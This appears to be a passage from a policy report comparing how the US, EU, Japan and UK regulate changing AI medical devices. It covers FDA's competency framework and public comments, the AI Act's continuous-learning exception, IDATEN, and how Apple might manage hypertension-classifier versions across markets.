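FDA received more than 500 comments by the October deadline, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a maker needs. But the Chamber, a business federation, doesn't want a device's position on the grid to determine its legal class or route to market. Covington had already noted that the paper doesn't explain how the grid relates to FDA's three device classes.

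The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries on the grid could lead companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. It objects to treating every product for patients as riskier, since a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment differs from one that tells them to change their medication today. It wants FDA to test devices on specific tasks and rejects the word "competency", which it fears would suggest that a device has general, human-like ability.

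Others want FDA to do more. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards were still too loose and that she considered commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants closer oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers advertise them for health. The more than 100 comments on an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices were similarly divided. According to MedTech Dive, patients asked for stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules.

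The competency approach also has a legal difficulty. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. US states license doctors, while FDA regulates products, so a device that passed an exam modelled on a doctor's might come under both kinds of regulator, or neither might take responsibility for it.

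The Chamber's objection to "competency" is its easiest to meet, because FDA's proposed benchmarks already divide the work into specific skills. The approach would be less useful for a shared encoder, which has no conversation to examine. Passing a benchmark on ten common diseases would also be weak evidence of how the encoder performs on another disease.

### The European Union

Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said in the agency's announcement that the new approach could become "a potential model for regulators around the world". The European Union already has a rule for AI systems that keep learning, but the rule does not yet apply to medical devices.

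The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. HTNF would probably be in class IIa. The maker of such a device pays a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, to assess its quality system and a sample of its technical documents, and no central agency clears the device. The maker then applies the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU. The maker must tell the notified body about any planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices.

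The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. An AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes to it and its performance are not substantial if the maker specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documents.

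This exception resembles a PCCP, but the Act expressly provides for continuous learning. The Act also requires makers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The exception could cover a personal hypertension model if Apple defined the learning procedure and the range of performance it would allow. Measuring that performance across millions of different models would still be a problem. A shared encoder extended to cover a new disease would also need a new assessment, because the product's purpose would change.

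The EU has postponed the deadline for high-risk AI in medical devices to comply with the AI Act from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026.

Besides a delay, device makers wanted a single set of rules. The European Parliament had supported giving them one by moving the AI requirements into the laws for each type of product. The Council, which represents national governments, preferred to keep both laws in force, and its position prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The final agreement includes a possible way to limit AI Act requirements where other law provides equivalent protection.

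Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, points out that a maker still goes through one combined assessment. But it warns that notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act before they can carry it out. If few obtain one in time, makers could wait longer for approval of an update.

A separate reform of the MDR could still reduce the overlap. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed giving the device rules precedence and moving the AI requirements into an annex of the MDR, a specialist from the notified body TÜV SÜD told RAPS. Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in December 2026, Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was aiming to vote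 in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU (2026). Parliament must then agree on a text with the Council, so a developer planning a classifier for 2028 doesn't yet know which law will contain its AI requirements.

### Japan

In 2020, Japan introduced IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), a scheme for planned improvements. The maker asks the regulator to confirm a plan of future changes and the tests for them. The maker can then make each planned change after notifying the regulator, without applying for another approval. Like a PCCP, the scheme works best when the maker knows in advance what it wants to change, so IDATEN helps little with a generative model that another company updates.

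Apple does not appear to have used IDATEN for HTNF. The review summary from PMDA, Japan's device regulator, lists special procedures on its first pages, and the box for IDATEN is empty. Japan approved HTNF on 5 November 2025, 211 days after Apple applied, which is about as long as FDA's review took. Apple may have asked for a plan since then. If it hasn't, an update that the American plan permits could need a new approval in Japan.

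The approval's one condition is that Apple work with medical societies to make sure people understand HTNF. This addresses the danger that wearers will assume they are healthy because they received no notification, which American labelling addresses only with a warning. The condition does not require Apple to measure the feature's accuracy after release. If an update changed how many cases HTNF missed, Apple would presumably need to revise what it had told doctors.

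PMDA's form also has a box for two-step approval, which lets a maker start with limited clinical evidence and seek fuller approval after collecting more. Japan therefore already has a formal version of the tradeoff FDA is considering. Apple didn't use the two-step route for HTNF either, since it applied with a completed clinical study.

### The United Kingdom

The UK plans to rely partly on other countries' decisions. Its regulator, the MHRA, is developing routes that could bring FDA-authorised devices to the British market faster. Health Tech World's *UK and US regulators forge new collaboration on medtech and AI* puts new device rules in 2026 and these routes in 2027. The routes could later cover devices from Australia, Canada and similar markets, according to PMLive. For now, Great Britain also accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark.

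Reliance avoids repeating a review, but it creates a problem when a product changes. If MHRA accepted HTNF because FDA had cleared it, MHRA would also have to decide whether to accept every later version that Apple released under the American plan. FDA doesn't review those versions before release, so MHRA could end up relying on a decision that no regulator had made, unless it examined the plan too.

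The UK has no finished policy on models that keep changing. In 2023, MHRA agreed with FDA and Health Canada on principles for change plans, which say that planned changes should be specific and bounded. In September 2025, it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend new rules, with members from Google and Microsoft among others. MHRA also tests difficult products in its AI Airlock programme. The programme's third phase was still ahead in April 2026, according to Yeo (2026) in *MHRA’s Commatteo Points To Pivotal Period For AI Regulation And Airlock 3*. In October, RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported that British and American regulators were still working on frameworks better suited to generative AI.

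### One watchOS release for different approvals

Suppose Apple retrains HTNF's network and the new model passes the test in its American plan. The table shows what Apple would probably have to do before it could use that model in each market.

| Market | Before release |
|---|---|
| United States | Record the test and update the instructions, as the plan requires |
| European Union | Decide whether the change is substantial and, if so, involve the notified body |
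| Japan | Seek approval for the change, unless Apple has obtained an IDATEN plan or the regulator considers the change minor |
| United Kingdom | Follow the route by which the feature reached the market, such as the CE mark |

Apple could delay the new model until every market allowed it. All wearers would then have the same version, but everyone would have to wait for the slowest approval. If the new model raised sensitivity from 41% to 45%, each month of delay would leave about 40,000 of every million wearers with hypertension without an alert they would otherwise have received.

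Alternatively, Apple could include both models in one watchOS release and select between them by market. It already controls features this way. After losing a patent dispute with the medical technology company Masimo, Apple began selling watches in the United States in January 2024 with the blood oxygen app disabled, while the app still worked on watches sold elsewhere that ran the same watchOS.

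To run a medical classifier, the software has to check the market, the watch model and the wearer's eligibility, then select an approved version of the classifier and the matching instructions. Eligibility may differ between markets. The FDA's indications for the hypertension notification feature (HTNF) exclude pregnant users, while the intended use in Japan's review summary mentions only age and previous diagnosis. The full Japanese instructions may be stricter.

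Keeping an old model also takes work, because Apple has to check it on each new watchOS release. If three versions of HTNF were in use on eight watch models, Apple would have 24 combinations to check instead of eight. Engineers would probably give the older versions less attention, and the wearers who depended on them would have no way of knowing.

Travel complicates the choice of version. If the watch selected a model by its current location, a two-week trip from Tokyo to San Francisco could put scores from two models into the same 30-day average, a mixture no study would have tested. Apple could avoid this by tying the model to the market where the wearer set up the feature and changing models only at the start of a new 30-day window. Apple would need the regulators' agreement, because a watch would sometimes run a version that the local regulator had not approved.
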